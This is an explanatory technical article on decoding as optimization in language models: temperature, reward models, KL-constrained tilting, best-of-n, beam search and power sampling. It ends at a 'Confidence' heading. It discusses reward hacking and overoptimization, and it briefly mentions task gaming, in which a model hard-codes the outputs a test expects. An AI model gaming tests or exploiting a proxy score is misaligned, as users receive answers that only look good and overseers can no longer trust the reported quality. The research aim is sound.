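# Decoding as Optimization, and When Optimizing a Language Model's Outputs Exploits the Signal

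## What a decoder does, and what it means to optimize a proxy

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Its predictions are numbers, and a separate procedure, the decoder, uses them to choose words. Engineers long treated that choice as a matter of adjusting a few settings. A growing family of methods instead treats it as an optimization problem, choosing a score that should be high for good answers and searching for an answer that scores highly. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change. The score may come from the model's own probabilities, from a second model, or from a network that predicts human preferences. Each of these scores is only a proxy for quality, so a decoder that optimizes one hard enough can return answers that score higher but are worse.

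### From a prefix to a response

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The text so far, meaning the user's prompt plus whatever the decoder has already added, is the prefix. The network converts the prefix into a long list of internal numbers called a hidden state. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, a last linear layer then maps the hidden state to one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any real number, so a function called the softmax converts the whole list into probabilities:

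$$p(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{\exp(s(v)/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(s(u)/\tau)}$$

Here $s(v)$ is the logit of token $v$, and $\tau$ is a positive number called the temperature. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1, the softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens the distribution to roughly 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, and raising it to 2 flattens it to roughly 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The temperature changes how far the top token's probability exceeds the others, but not the ranking of the tokens.

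The decoder now chooses a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so in the example at temperature 1 it picks the second token about a quarter of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, while very high temperatures make all tokens nearly equally likely. With either method, the decoder appends the chosen token to the prefix, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats until it reaches a stop token or a length limit.

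The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Sampling token by token at temperature 1 therefore draws a whole response from the model's distribution over responses. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step and can miss the most probable response, so maximizing even an objective as simple as the response's probability requires a search. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A but 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A, so its response has probability at most 0.30, while the best response starting with B has probability 0.36.

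The unmodified language model, with its distribution over responses, is the reference model. Every decoder that optimizes something starts from it and moves away.

### Scores that stand in for quality

*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of inference methods, starts from a user who has some measure of how acceptable an output is. The user might want a correct proof, or a summary that is both accurate and readable. In practice nobody can write that measure down or compute it, so a decoder maximizes a proxy. In the survey's notation, a reward function approximates acceptability, and the scoring function that is run approximates the reward function.

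The most common stand-in for human judgment is a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a complete response and returns a single number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Engineers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that yields a single score, and train it on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. The training assumes that the chance of a person preferring response $a$ to response $b$ depends on the difference between their scores:

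$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_a - r_b))}$$

A response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. These predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. A reward of 4.2 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scores of other responses.

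A process reward model scores each step of an unfinished answer, which suits long mathematical reasoning. It is trained on individual steps labeled correct, neutral or incorrect. A decoder can use the step scores to abandon a bad line of reasoning early, or combine them into one score for the finished solution. The combined score depends on the method. Step scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 give 0.68 if the decoder averages them, but 0.20 if it takes the lowest. A valid but pointless step can score well because, as Lambert notes, the labels concern the validity of a step and do not necessarily track whether the solution is on the right path.

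A third option is an internal signal, which the decoder computes from the generating model's own probabilities, confidence, or hidden states. This requires no extra training, but a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

The proxy signal is the computable score that the decoder optimizes, whatever its source, and the true reward is the quality that people actually want. The true reward is easy to check afterwards for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but measuring helpfulness takes many human judgments, which are expensive to collect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used one large, fixed reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model's scores are defined as the true reward, and smaller reward models trained on its preferences serve as the proxies. Many later experiments copy this setup. It makes the true reward measurable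 at any scale, but it replaces people with another network whose own errors go unmeasured.

A proxy can differ from the true goal for several reasons. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) separate the difficulty of expressing human goals in a formula from the errors added by finite data and computing power. Lambert gives examples of such errors in reward models, which can give high scores to wordy, confident-sounding answers that help no more than shorter ones, or to rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

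### How far the decoder has moved

To say how hard a decoder pushes, researchers need a measure of how much it has changed the model's output. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a decoder with output distribution $q$ and a reference model with distribution $p$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

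If a reference model gives a short answer 90% of the time and a long one 10% of the time, a decoder that returns each half the time has a divergence from it of $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51 nats. Always returning the long answer gives a divergence of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats, while always returning the short answer gives only 0.11 nats. The divergence is large when the decoder often produces output that the reference model rarely produces, and infinite when the decoder produces output that the reference model could never produce.

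KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it isn't a true distance, though people often call it one. In the even-split case, swapping them gives 0.37 instead of 0.51. KL divergence also counts every change, including those unrelated to the score. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model's output can raise the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the true reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal.

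### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. In the blunter popular version, a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it. A reward model relies on regularities of this kind. It learns which features go with good answers among the responses in its training data, and a decoder then searches for responses where those features are extreme.

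Suppose that 89% of a reference model's answers are ordinary, with a proxy score and a true reward of 0. Another 10% are good and score 1 on both. The last 1% are padded with confident filler and have a proxy score of 2 but a true reward of −1. Suppose also that the decoder uses best-of-n, which samples n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

| Answers sampled (n) | Chance of returning padding | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
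|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 17 | 16% | 1.02 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.63 | −0.27 |

Drawing more samples mostly replaces ordinary answers with good ones up to about 17 samples, after which it mostly replaces good answers with padding. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so someone who watched only that column would miss the decline.

Overoptimization is the range in which the proxy score still rises while the true reward falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) tests for this by checking whether, from one level of optimization pressure to the next, the average proxy score rises while independently assessed task performance falls. The step from 17 samples to 100 in the table meets this test. The paper acknowledges that the test misses some cases. An exploit can exist before any optimization, like the 1% of padded answers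 above, or it can raise the proxy score without changing quality. The paper also warns against reading too much into the gap between the two numbers. The gap changes with the proxy's units or zero point, so experimenters do better to report both curves.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting by what the two diverging numbers measure. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model improves on the proxy, even on new prompts, but the proxy measures the wrong thing.

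*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking for decoding methods with one setting, such as n, where increasing the setting raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence. Reward hacking occurs if, past some value of the setting, the average true reward falls while the other two keep rising. That value is the hacking threshold, which is 17 in the table. There may be no threshold, because the true reward may rise throughout if the proxy is good enough, or fall from the start if it is bad enough. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and shows that this condition is very demanding.

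Most papers on decoding use "reward hacking" in this statistical sense, which requires no intent from the model. In the table, the model never changes, and its output already included the padded answers. Others use the phrase more broadly. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates two phenomena that go by the name. In the first, training reinforces undesired behavior because a faulty reward function scores it highly. In the second, which the post calls task gaming, a model cheats on a task in its prompt, for instance by hard-coding the outputs that a software test expects. The two often occur together, but they can occur separately, and they need different remedies. A decoder that selects padded answers is closest to the first, except that nothing reinforces the behavior.

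### Changing the weights or changing the output

Training and decoding can optimize the same signal. Reinforcement learning against a reward model generates responses, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The change persists in every later conversation. An inference method changes which output the user receives without changing the weights. It must repeat its computation for every prompt, and an operator can turn it down or off at any time. Welleck and colleagues show that both methods can aim at the same target distribution, one by updating the model and then sampling normally, the other by reweighting the original model's choices as it generates. An inference method can therefore exploit a flawed signal even though the weights stay the same.

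A decoder that optimizes a proxy has three parts: a signal, an optimizer that finds or builds high-scoring output, and a constraint that keeps the output near the reference model. In best-of-n, the signal is usually a reward model, the optimizer samples outputs and compares them, and the constraint comes from drawing a modest number of samples, all from the reference model. Other methods make the constraint explicit. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) maximize the expected proxy reward within a fixed budget of KL divergence from the reference model, which limits the optimization pressure. The constraint matters because a reward model has usually learned from text much like the reference model's own, and has little basis for scoring text that is very different.

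Someone building such a decoder has to decide how strongly to optimize a given signal before the answers get worse. Maier and colleagues, writing about training general-purpose AI, argue that nobody can know in advance where that point is. Khalaf and colleagues propose to find it by scoring a sample of responses with both the proxy and the true reward, then setting the decoder's strength from the result. The two positions are compatible, but the second requires some access to the true reward, and people often use a proxy because they lack that access.

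## Writing the decoder as an optimization problem

A decoder's signal and constraint can be written as a single formula, and the optimizer is the procedure that solves it. Ji and colleagues write the formula for one token at a time. In their version, the decoder first picks a probability distribution over the next token, then samples from that distribution or takes its most probable token.

### The problem at a single token

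Call the chosen distribution $q$. It is a list of probabilities, one per token in the vocabulary, with no negative entries and a total of one. The set of all such lists is the probability simplex. With three tokens it is a triangle, and each corner puts all the probability on one token. If $s(v)$ is the score of token $v$, the decoder solves

$$\max_{q} \; \sum_v q(v)\,s(v) - \lambda\,\Omega(q) \quad \text{subject to } q \in C$$

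The sum is the average score of a token drawn from $q$. The regularizer $\Omega$ penalizes some property of the distribution, such as being too concentrated, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The set $C$ contains the distributions that obey any hard rules, such as a ban on certain tokens.

To find the solution, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one token to another. The move pays off if the second token has the higher marginal value, which is

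$$m(v) = s(v) - \lambda\,\frac{\partial \Omega}{\partial q(v)}$$

At the best $q$, no such move can help, so every token with positive probability must have the same marginal value, $\eta$, and every allowed token with zero probability must have a marginal value of at most $\eta$. If $\Omega$ is convex (bowl-shaped), any distribution that satisfies these conditions is optimal.

The familiar decoders follow from different choices of $\Omega$ and $C$. With $\lambda = 0$, a token's marginal value is its score, so only the top-scoring token can have positive probability, which is greedy decoding. Softmax sampling comes from the negative entropy, $\Omega(q) = \sum_v q(v) \ln q(v)$, a penalty that is smallest when the probabilities are equal. Its derivative is $1 + \ln q(v)$, so the condition becomes $s(v) - \lambda(1 + \ln q(v)) = \eta$. Solving for $q(v)$ shows that it is proportional to $\exp(s(v)/\lambda)$,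 which is the softmax with temperature $\lambda$. A token's marginal value grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, so this penalty never reduces a token's probability to zero.

Top-k and top-p sampling keep the entropy penalty and restrict the set of tokens. Top-k allows only the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. Top-p allows the smallest set of highest-scoring tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. In the earlier example, where the three tokens have probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, top-k with $k = 2$ drops the third token and rescales the others to 0.731 and 0.269. Top-p with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the same two tokens, and with a threshold of 0.7 it keeps only the first.

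The formula explains less about these two methods than about softmax, because the designer still chooses the allowed tokens by the old rule before solving the optimization problem. Other penalties can give tokens zero probability without a separate rule to exclude them. The quadratic penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v q(v)^2$ with $\lambda = 2$ gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and exactly 0, while the entropy penalty with the same $\lambda$ gives the third token a probability of 0.12.

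### Adding a signal to the logits

Now suppose that the decoder has a separate signal $r(v)$ for each token, perhaps from a second model, and should stay close to the reference model's distribution $p$. The KL divergence from $p$ is a natural penalty, so the decoder maximizes $\sum_v q(v)\,r(v) - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$. The derivative of the divergence is $\ln(q(v)/p(v)) + 1$, and the same condition as before gives

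$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)\exp(r(v)/\lambda)}{\sum_u p(u)\exp(r(u)/\lambda)}$$

The solution multiplies each token's reference probability $p(v)$ by $\exp(w\,r(v))$, where $w = 1/\lambda$, and then rescales the results to sum to one. Since $\ln p(v)$ is the token's logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, this is the same as adding $w\,r(v)$ to each logit and applying the softmax. Contrastive and guided decoding do this with various signals.

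In this example, the same three tokens have signals of 0, 1 and 3, and the token with the highest signal is the least probable under the reference model.

| Weight $w$ | First token | Second token | Third token | Average signal | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.33 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.114 | 0.844 | 2.65 | 2.47 |

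At weight 1 all three new logits are 3, so the signal exactly cancels the reference model's preferences. At weight 2 they are 3, 4 and 6, and the third token, which the reference model would choose about once in 28 draws, now appears in roughly five draws out of six. If that token's signal was a mistake, the decoder now repeats the mistake in most draws.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that this solution is unique. Any other distribution scores below the maximum by exactly $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from the solution. With $\lambda = 1$, the equal split in the table scores $1.33 - 0.58 = 0.75$. The unchanged reference model scores 0.36, and always choosing the third token scores −0.35, because its KL penalty of 3.35 nats exceeds its signal of 3.

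The same formula also comes out of an iterative method. Many objectives have no closed-form solution, so a program has to improve $q$ step by step. Ordinary gradient ascent adds a multiple of the gradient to $q$ and then moves to the nearest valid distribution in straight-line distance. Mirror ascent, which Ji and colleagues recommend for probabilities, measures closeness by KL divergence instead. Its update is

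$$q_{\text{new}}(v) \propto q_{\text{old}}(v)\exp(\rho\,g(v))$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\rho$ is the step size. If the objective is just the average signal, its gradient is the signal itself. One step of size $\rho$ from the reference model then gives $p(v)\exp(\rho\,r(v))$, rescaled, which is the KL-penalized solution with weight $\rho$. Adding a signal to the logits is therefore a gradient step, with the weight as its step size. For a fixed signal the steps accumulate, so two steps of size 1 give the last row of the table. An ordinary gradient step of size 1 would instead put all the probability on the third token at once, because it adds the signal to each probability without regard to how rare the token was.

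Training can change a model's distribution in the same way. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyzes a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which a model mixes a fixed set of strategies and an automatic checker rewards correct answers. Training raises each strategy's logit in proportion to its average success, so the result is the original mixture multiplied by an exponential of average success. The length of training takes the place of the decoder's weight.

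*Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the signal is the model's own logit, the KL formula only lowers the temperature, because it adds a multiple of each logit to itself. With $\lambda = 1$, it doubles every logit, which is the same as sampling at temperature 0.5. A different kind of decoder needs either an outside signal or a term that changes the gaps between tokens' logits by different factors.

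### Designing a decoder from an objective

Ji and colleagues built one such term for systems that generate several responses to a prompt and then choose among them or take a vote. Repeating the most likely continuation wastes samples in such a system. If the decoder draws $K$ tokens from $q$, token $v$ appears at least once with probability $1 - (1 - q(v))^K$. Their decoder, Best-of-K, adds a reward for this coverage:

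$$\max_q \; \sum_v q(v)s(v) - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) + \lambda\beta \sum_v c(v)\left[1 - (1 - q(v))^K\right]$$

The weights $c(v)$ favor tokens worth covering, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the coverage reward. Extra probability raises a rare token's chance of appearing more than a common token's. With 16 draws, a token of probability 0.01 appears at least once 15% of the time, and one of probability 0.1 appears 81% of the time. A token of probability 0.7 is almost certain to appear, and would be even if it lost some probability. Best-of-K never compares finished responses, so it differs from best-of-n despite the similar name. The coverage reward is also only a local proxy for variety among responses, because responses usually diverge after a few tokens and no longer share a prefix.

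The objective has no closed-form solution, so the decoder runs five mirror-ascent steps at each token, starting from the reference distribution. Ji and colleagues tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open math model. They compared it with plain sampling and top-k sampling from the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The Best-of-K column uses $\beta = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.2$.

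| Temperature | Plain sampling | Top-k | Best-of-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 72.2% | 72.8% | 72.6% |
| 0.25 | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71.8% |
| 0.50 | 69.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| 0.70 | 64.4% | 65.0% | 72.4% |
| 0.90 | 53.0% | 56.2% | 71.6% |

At temperature 0.9, Best-of-K raises accuracy from 53.0% to 71.6%. But plain sampling reaches 72.2% at temperature 0.1, so most of the gain comes from undoing the damage from a high temperature. Across all the settings the paper reports on this benchmark, the highest score for Best-of-K is 74.2%, against 73.4% for top-k, a difference of four problems. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, plain sampling at temperature 0.1 had this model's best score, 56.7%.

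Part of the improvement probably comes from a lower temperature rather than from coverage. The first two terms of the objective only lower the temperature, and with $\lambda = 0.2$ their exact solution would reduce a temperature of 0.9 to below 0.2. Five steps may not reduce it that far, but they move it in that direction. The published comparison also reports only accuracy, not how often a group of $K$ responses contains a correct one, which the coverage term is meant to increase.

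The steps add little computation because they reuse logits that the model has already produced. Running time on MATH500 rose from 15.84 to 16.88 seconds. Taking more steps solves the problem more exactly, but in a separate test at temperature 0.7, accuracy stopped improving after about five steps per token. It was 69.6% with two steps, 73.0% with five, 71.6% with ten and 72.8% with twenty.

Composable decoding extends the idea to any weighted sum of penalties. The optimality condition stays simple, because each penalty just adds its own derivative to a token's marginal value. Ji, Khamis and colleagues released a library, CompoSimplex, in which a user picks a rule for the allowed tokens, a mix of penalties, and a solver. The penalties include KL divergence, entropy, a coverage term, and a diversity term that favors tokens moderately below the top one. Their experiments measure groups of responses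 as well as single ones, which also separates the effect of the KL term from the rest. These are their MATH500 results for Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, with top-k sampling at temperature 0.5:

| Added penalty | One response correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 90.0% |
| KL | 64.4% | 88.4% |
| Diversity | 56.0% | 91.0% |
| KL and diversity | 64.4% | 90.0% |

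The KL penalty alone, which amounts to a lower temperature, accounts for the whole gain in single-response accuracy. Adding the diversity term restores the variety that the KL penalty removed. The combination beats plain top-k at the same temperature, but at a well-chosen temperature of 0.25 its advantage was only 2.4 points on single responses (65.2% against 62.8%), and both decoders scored 92.0% on groups of 16. Generation with penalties that need an iterative solver took 1.13 to 2.88 times as long as ordinary decoding.

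The same experiments contain a small case of overoptimization. In this objective, a larger $\lambda$ strengthens the diversity term, whereas in the KL formula it holds the decoder closer to the reference model. With the diversity term alone, raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2 increased the diversity score from 0.08 to 0.27 and reduced single-response accuracy from 62.4% to 39.8%. With the KL term included, accuracy at $\lambda = 2$ was 57.0%, but the KL term seems to have helped mainly by making the decoder optimize less strongly for diversity. The diversity score there was only 0.14, and the diversity term alone had an accuracy of 56.0% at about the same score.

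### From one token to a whole response

The derivation of the KL formula never used the fact that $v$ was a single token. Replacing it with a complete response $y$ gives the tilted distribution:

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\exp(w\,r(y))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} p(y')\exp(w\,r(y'))$$

This distribution maximizes the average score of a response minus $1/w$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Physicists call this form the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that it appeared in control theory in the mid-2000s and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

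In practice, the normalizing sum $Z$ has too many terms to compute, so we can't sample from the distribution directly. It had three terms in the three-token example, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, it has about $10^{470}$. Each term requires the model's probability for a response and that response's score.

Practical methods avoid computing $Z$. It cancels in the ratio of two responses' tilted probabilities, which depends only on the responses' own probabilities and scores. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses this ratio in a program that repeatedly regenerates a response from a random point onward, then keeps or rejects the new version with a probability based on the ratio. With enough repetitions, the results follow the target distribution, but the number needed can grow exponentially with response length. Even a limited number made generation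 on MATH500 take about 8.8 times as much computation. Best-of-n approximates the tilted distribution with less computation, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) cites theoretical work on how close the approximation is.

Applying the formula at each token makes the sum easy, but it gives a different distribution over responses. Karan and Du use the log-probability of the whole response as the score, so the tilted distribution raises each response's probability to a power $\alpha = 1 + w$ and rescales. Sampling each token at temperature $1/\alpha$ does not produce this distribution, though many people assume it does.

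Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each full response has probability 0.2. After B, only one continuation is possible, so that response has probability 0.4. With $\alpha = 2$, token-level sampling squares 0.6 and 0.4 and picks A 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives A a total of $3 \times 0.04 = 0.12$ and B a total of 0.16, so B has probability 57% under the tilted distribution. Low-temperature sampling can therefore favor a first token with many mediocre continuations when the tilted distribution favors one that leads to a single very probable response.

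A correction factor for each token would remove the difference. For scores that add up token by token, Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* that the exact rule multiplies each token's reweighted probability by the average of $\exp(w \times \text{future score})$ over all of the model's possible completions. In the example, this factor is 1/3 for A and 1 for B, which turns 0.36 and 0.16 into the correct 0.12 and 0.16. In general, computing the factor is as hard as computing $Z$.

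Token-by-token methods leave the factor out, which is harmless only at the last token. Tan and colleagues bound the resulting error in the next-token distribution by $\tanh(n\,w\,r_{\max})$, where $n$ is the number of tokens whose scores the decoder ignores and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible score per token. With $w = 1$ and $r_{\max} = 0.1$, the bound is 0.46 when five tokens remain. When a hundred remain, it is practically 1, the largest possible error, so the bound is uninformative for most of a long response.

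### When the optimum is a bad answer

The formulas work for any score, so they don't guarantee that the score is worth maximizing. A better solver only gets closer to whatever maximizes that score.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tested this with the power-$\alpha$ target. They first found that practical samplers don't sample from that target. For example, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, estimate the correction factor from a few sampled continuations. The probabilities of long continuations differ so much that the most probable one dominates the average, so the method in effect searches for likely text almost regardless of $\alpha$.

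Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to match the target itself, with $\alpha = 4$. Each additional token multiplies a response's probability by at most one, so the target favors short responses, and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into answers too short to be useful. The approximate sampler from *Power-SMC* (2026), which extends many partial responses at once and copies the promising ones, avoided this collapse because it did not reach the optimum. It raised the same model's MATH500 accuracy to 70.6%, from 63.1% with low-temperature sampling. Fine-tuning did better than the sampler on the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions (78.4% against 76.9%), but worse on a smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini (43.6% against 46.6%).

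An objective can also be wrong for how the samples are used. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) combined the same target with majority voting, which samples several responses and returns the most common answer. The voted answers got worse in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points, even where the total probability of correct responses rose. Suppose sharpening raises the correct answer from 40% to 45% and the leading wrong answer from 30% to 50%, by taking probability from less common wrong answers. A single response is now right more often, but a vote over many responses returns the wrong answer.

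Yang and colleagues also found that the same exponent can barely change the distribution for one prompt and nearly collapse it for another. For $\alpha$ close to 1, the KL divergence is about $(\alpha - 1)^2/2$ times the variance of the log-probability across the model's responses to the prompt. They fixed both faults by replacing each response's log-probability in the score with its rank among responses to the same prompt, and by capping the reward near the top of the ranking so that a few very probable responses can't outweigh the rest.

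## Choosing the signal: the model's own probability, confidence and hidden states

The power-α target scores a response by its log-probability, which the decoder has already computed by the time the response ends. Two other internal signals need little extra computation. One measures how confident the model was at each token, and the other comes from a small classifier that reads the hidden states. All three correlate somewhat with quality on ordinary outputs, but each fails in its own way when a decoder searches hard for high scores.

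### Likelihood and beam search

The log-probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum over its $T$ tokens:

$$\ln p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Models learn from text that is mostly sensible, so sensible continuations tend to get higher probabilities than nonsense. Researchers in machine translation therefore searched for the most probable output. Their standard method, beam search, extends each partial translation by every possible next token and keeps the $k$ most probable results at each step. With $k = 1$, this is greedy decoding. In the statistical translation systems that came before neural networks, a wider beam (a larger $k$) usually gave better translations.

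Neural systems did not follow that pattern. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) tested eight language pairs and found that quality peaked at beam widths from 4 (Czech to English) to about 30 (English to Romanian), then fell as the beam widened. Wider beams found more probable translations, but these were shorter, because likelihood favors short outputs here, as it does with the power-α target. Dividing the log-probability by the length moved the best widths to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, but quality still fell at larger widths.

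Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, then used an exact search to find the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so their program could discard any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one found so far. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

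| Search method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Returned an empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search gave usable translations only because it usually failed to find the most probable one. Better training reduced the problem, but a stronger model's most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. Requiring translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence didn't solve it either, because many of the most probable translations were then not much longer than the minimum.

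This can happen even when a model is well trained. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) imagine a perfect model of slightly dirty data, where one of ten bad outputs replaces the original in a fraction of the training examples. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, a good one stays the most probable as long as fewer than a third of the examples are bad. But a scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, each with a tiny probability. One of the ten bad outputs then becomes the most probable if the bad fraction exceeds about $8 \times 10^{-30}$. A search for the most probable output would return that bad output every time, even if the bad fraction were so small that sampling would almost never produce it.

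One real example is a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The translation model gave the empty output a log-probability of −7.91, so sampling would return it about once in 2,700 draws. The best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people," had a log-probability of −9.60, making it about one-fifth as probable as the empty output. The same pattern appeared in LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters, whose most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figures were 16% and 7.7% for Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The most probable response was empty most often for open-ended prompts, as the argument predicts, because their good answers are the most varied.

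Searching for high-probability text also favors other kinds of low-variety output. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) found that beam search copied the source sentence instead of translating it 2.6% of the time with a beam of 1 and 3.5% of the time with a beam of 20. In open-ended writing, the typical failure is repetition. Yoshida and colleagues cite Holtzman and colleagues (2019), who showed that GPT-2, an early language model, produced degenerate text under beam search. Once a phrase has appeared several times, another copy is easy to predict, so repeating it lowers the log-probability only slightly.

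Beam search is still used in translation, where *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that small beams of 3 to 5 typically beat greedy decoding. Developers of conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned it, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).

### Whether likely answers are right in newer models

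Likelihood has regained favor for mathematics and code. Karan and Du's sampler uses only the base model's probabilities, with no further training, yet with a single response per question it performed about as well as a leading reinforcement learning method. This raises the question of when a more probable answer is more likely to be correct.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, ran eight decoding methods on six benchmarks with Qwen and Olmo models of up to 8 billion parameters. Across questions in a benchmark, the more probable answers were usually correct more often, especially on MATH500. But among 32 responses to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero on every benchmark except MATH500. The correlation within a question is the relevant one for decoding, because a decoder chooses only among responses to one question.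 The correlation across questions can arise just because easy questions get answers that are both probable and correct.

Zenn and Geiping also changed each method's settings to favor more probable responses. The responses almost always became more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method reliably beat plain low-temperature sampling across the benchmarks, even when they chose each method's best setting in hindsight.

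Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derive the exact condition for a single question. Let $P(\alpha)$ be the chance that a response drawn from the power-$\alpha$ target is correct, and let $\delta(\alpha)$ be the average log-probability of its correct responses minus that of its incorrect ones. Then

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,\delta(\alpha)$$

More sharpening increases accuracy exactly when correct responses are, on average, more probable than incorrect ones. As $\alpha$ grows, the average gap $\delta$ approaches the gap between the most probable correct response and the most probable incorrect one. If $\delta$ starts positive but its limit is negative, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls.

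Suppose a question has four correct responses with probability 0.15 each, one wrong response with probability 0.20, and twenty other wrong responses with probability 0.01 each.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct response | 60% | 68% | 56% | 29% | 4% |

Mild sharpening removes the twenty improbable mistakes. Further sharpening moves probability from the correct responses to the popular mistake, so this question has a hacking threshold a little below 2. Other questions have a higher threshold or none. On 20 MATH500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at an exponent of 16 on one problem and reached 100% at 2 on another. The best single exponent for the whole set was 2, but its accuracy was on average 13 percentage points lower than that of the best exponent for each problem. Some of that gap is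 noise, because the highest of five estimated accuracies tends to be an overestimate.

Their decoder adjusts the exponent for each question. It has no access to which responses are correct, so it uses agreement among the sampled answers instead. This beat a fixed exponent on MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Agreement would be misleading on a question where most of the samples give the same wrong answer.

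### Confidence

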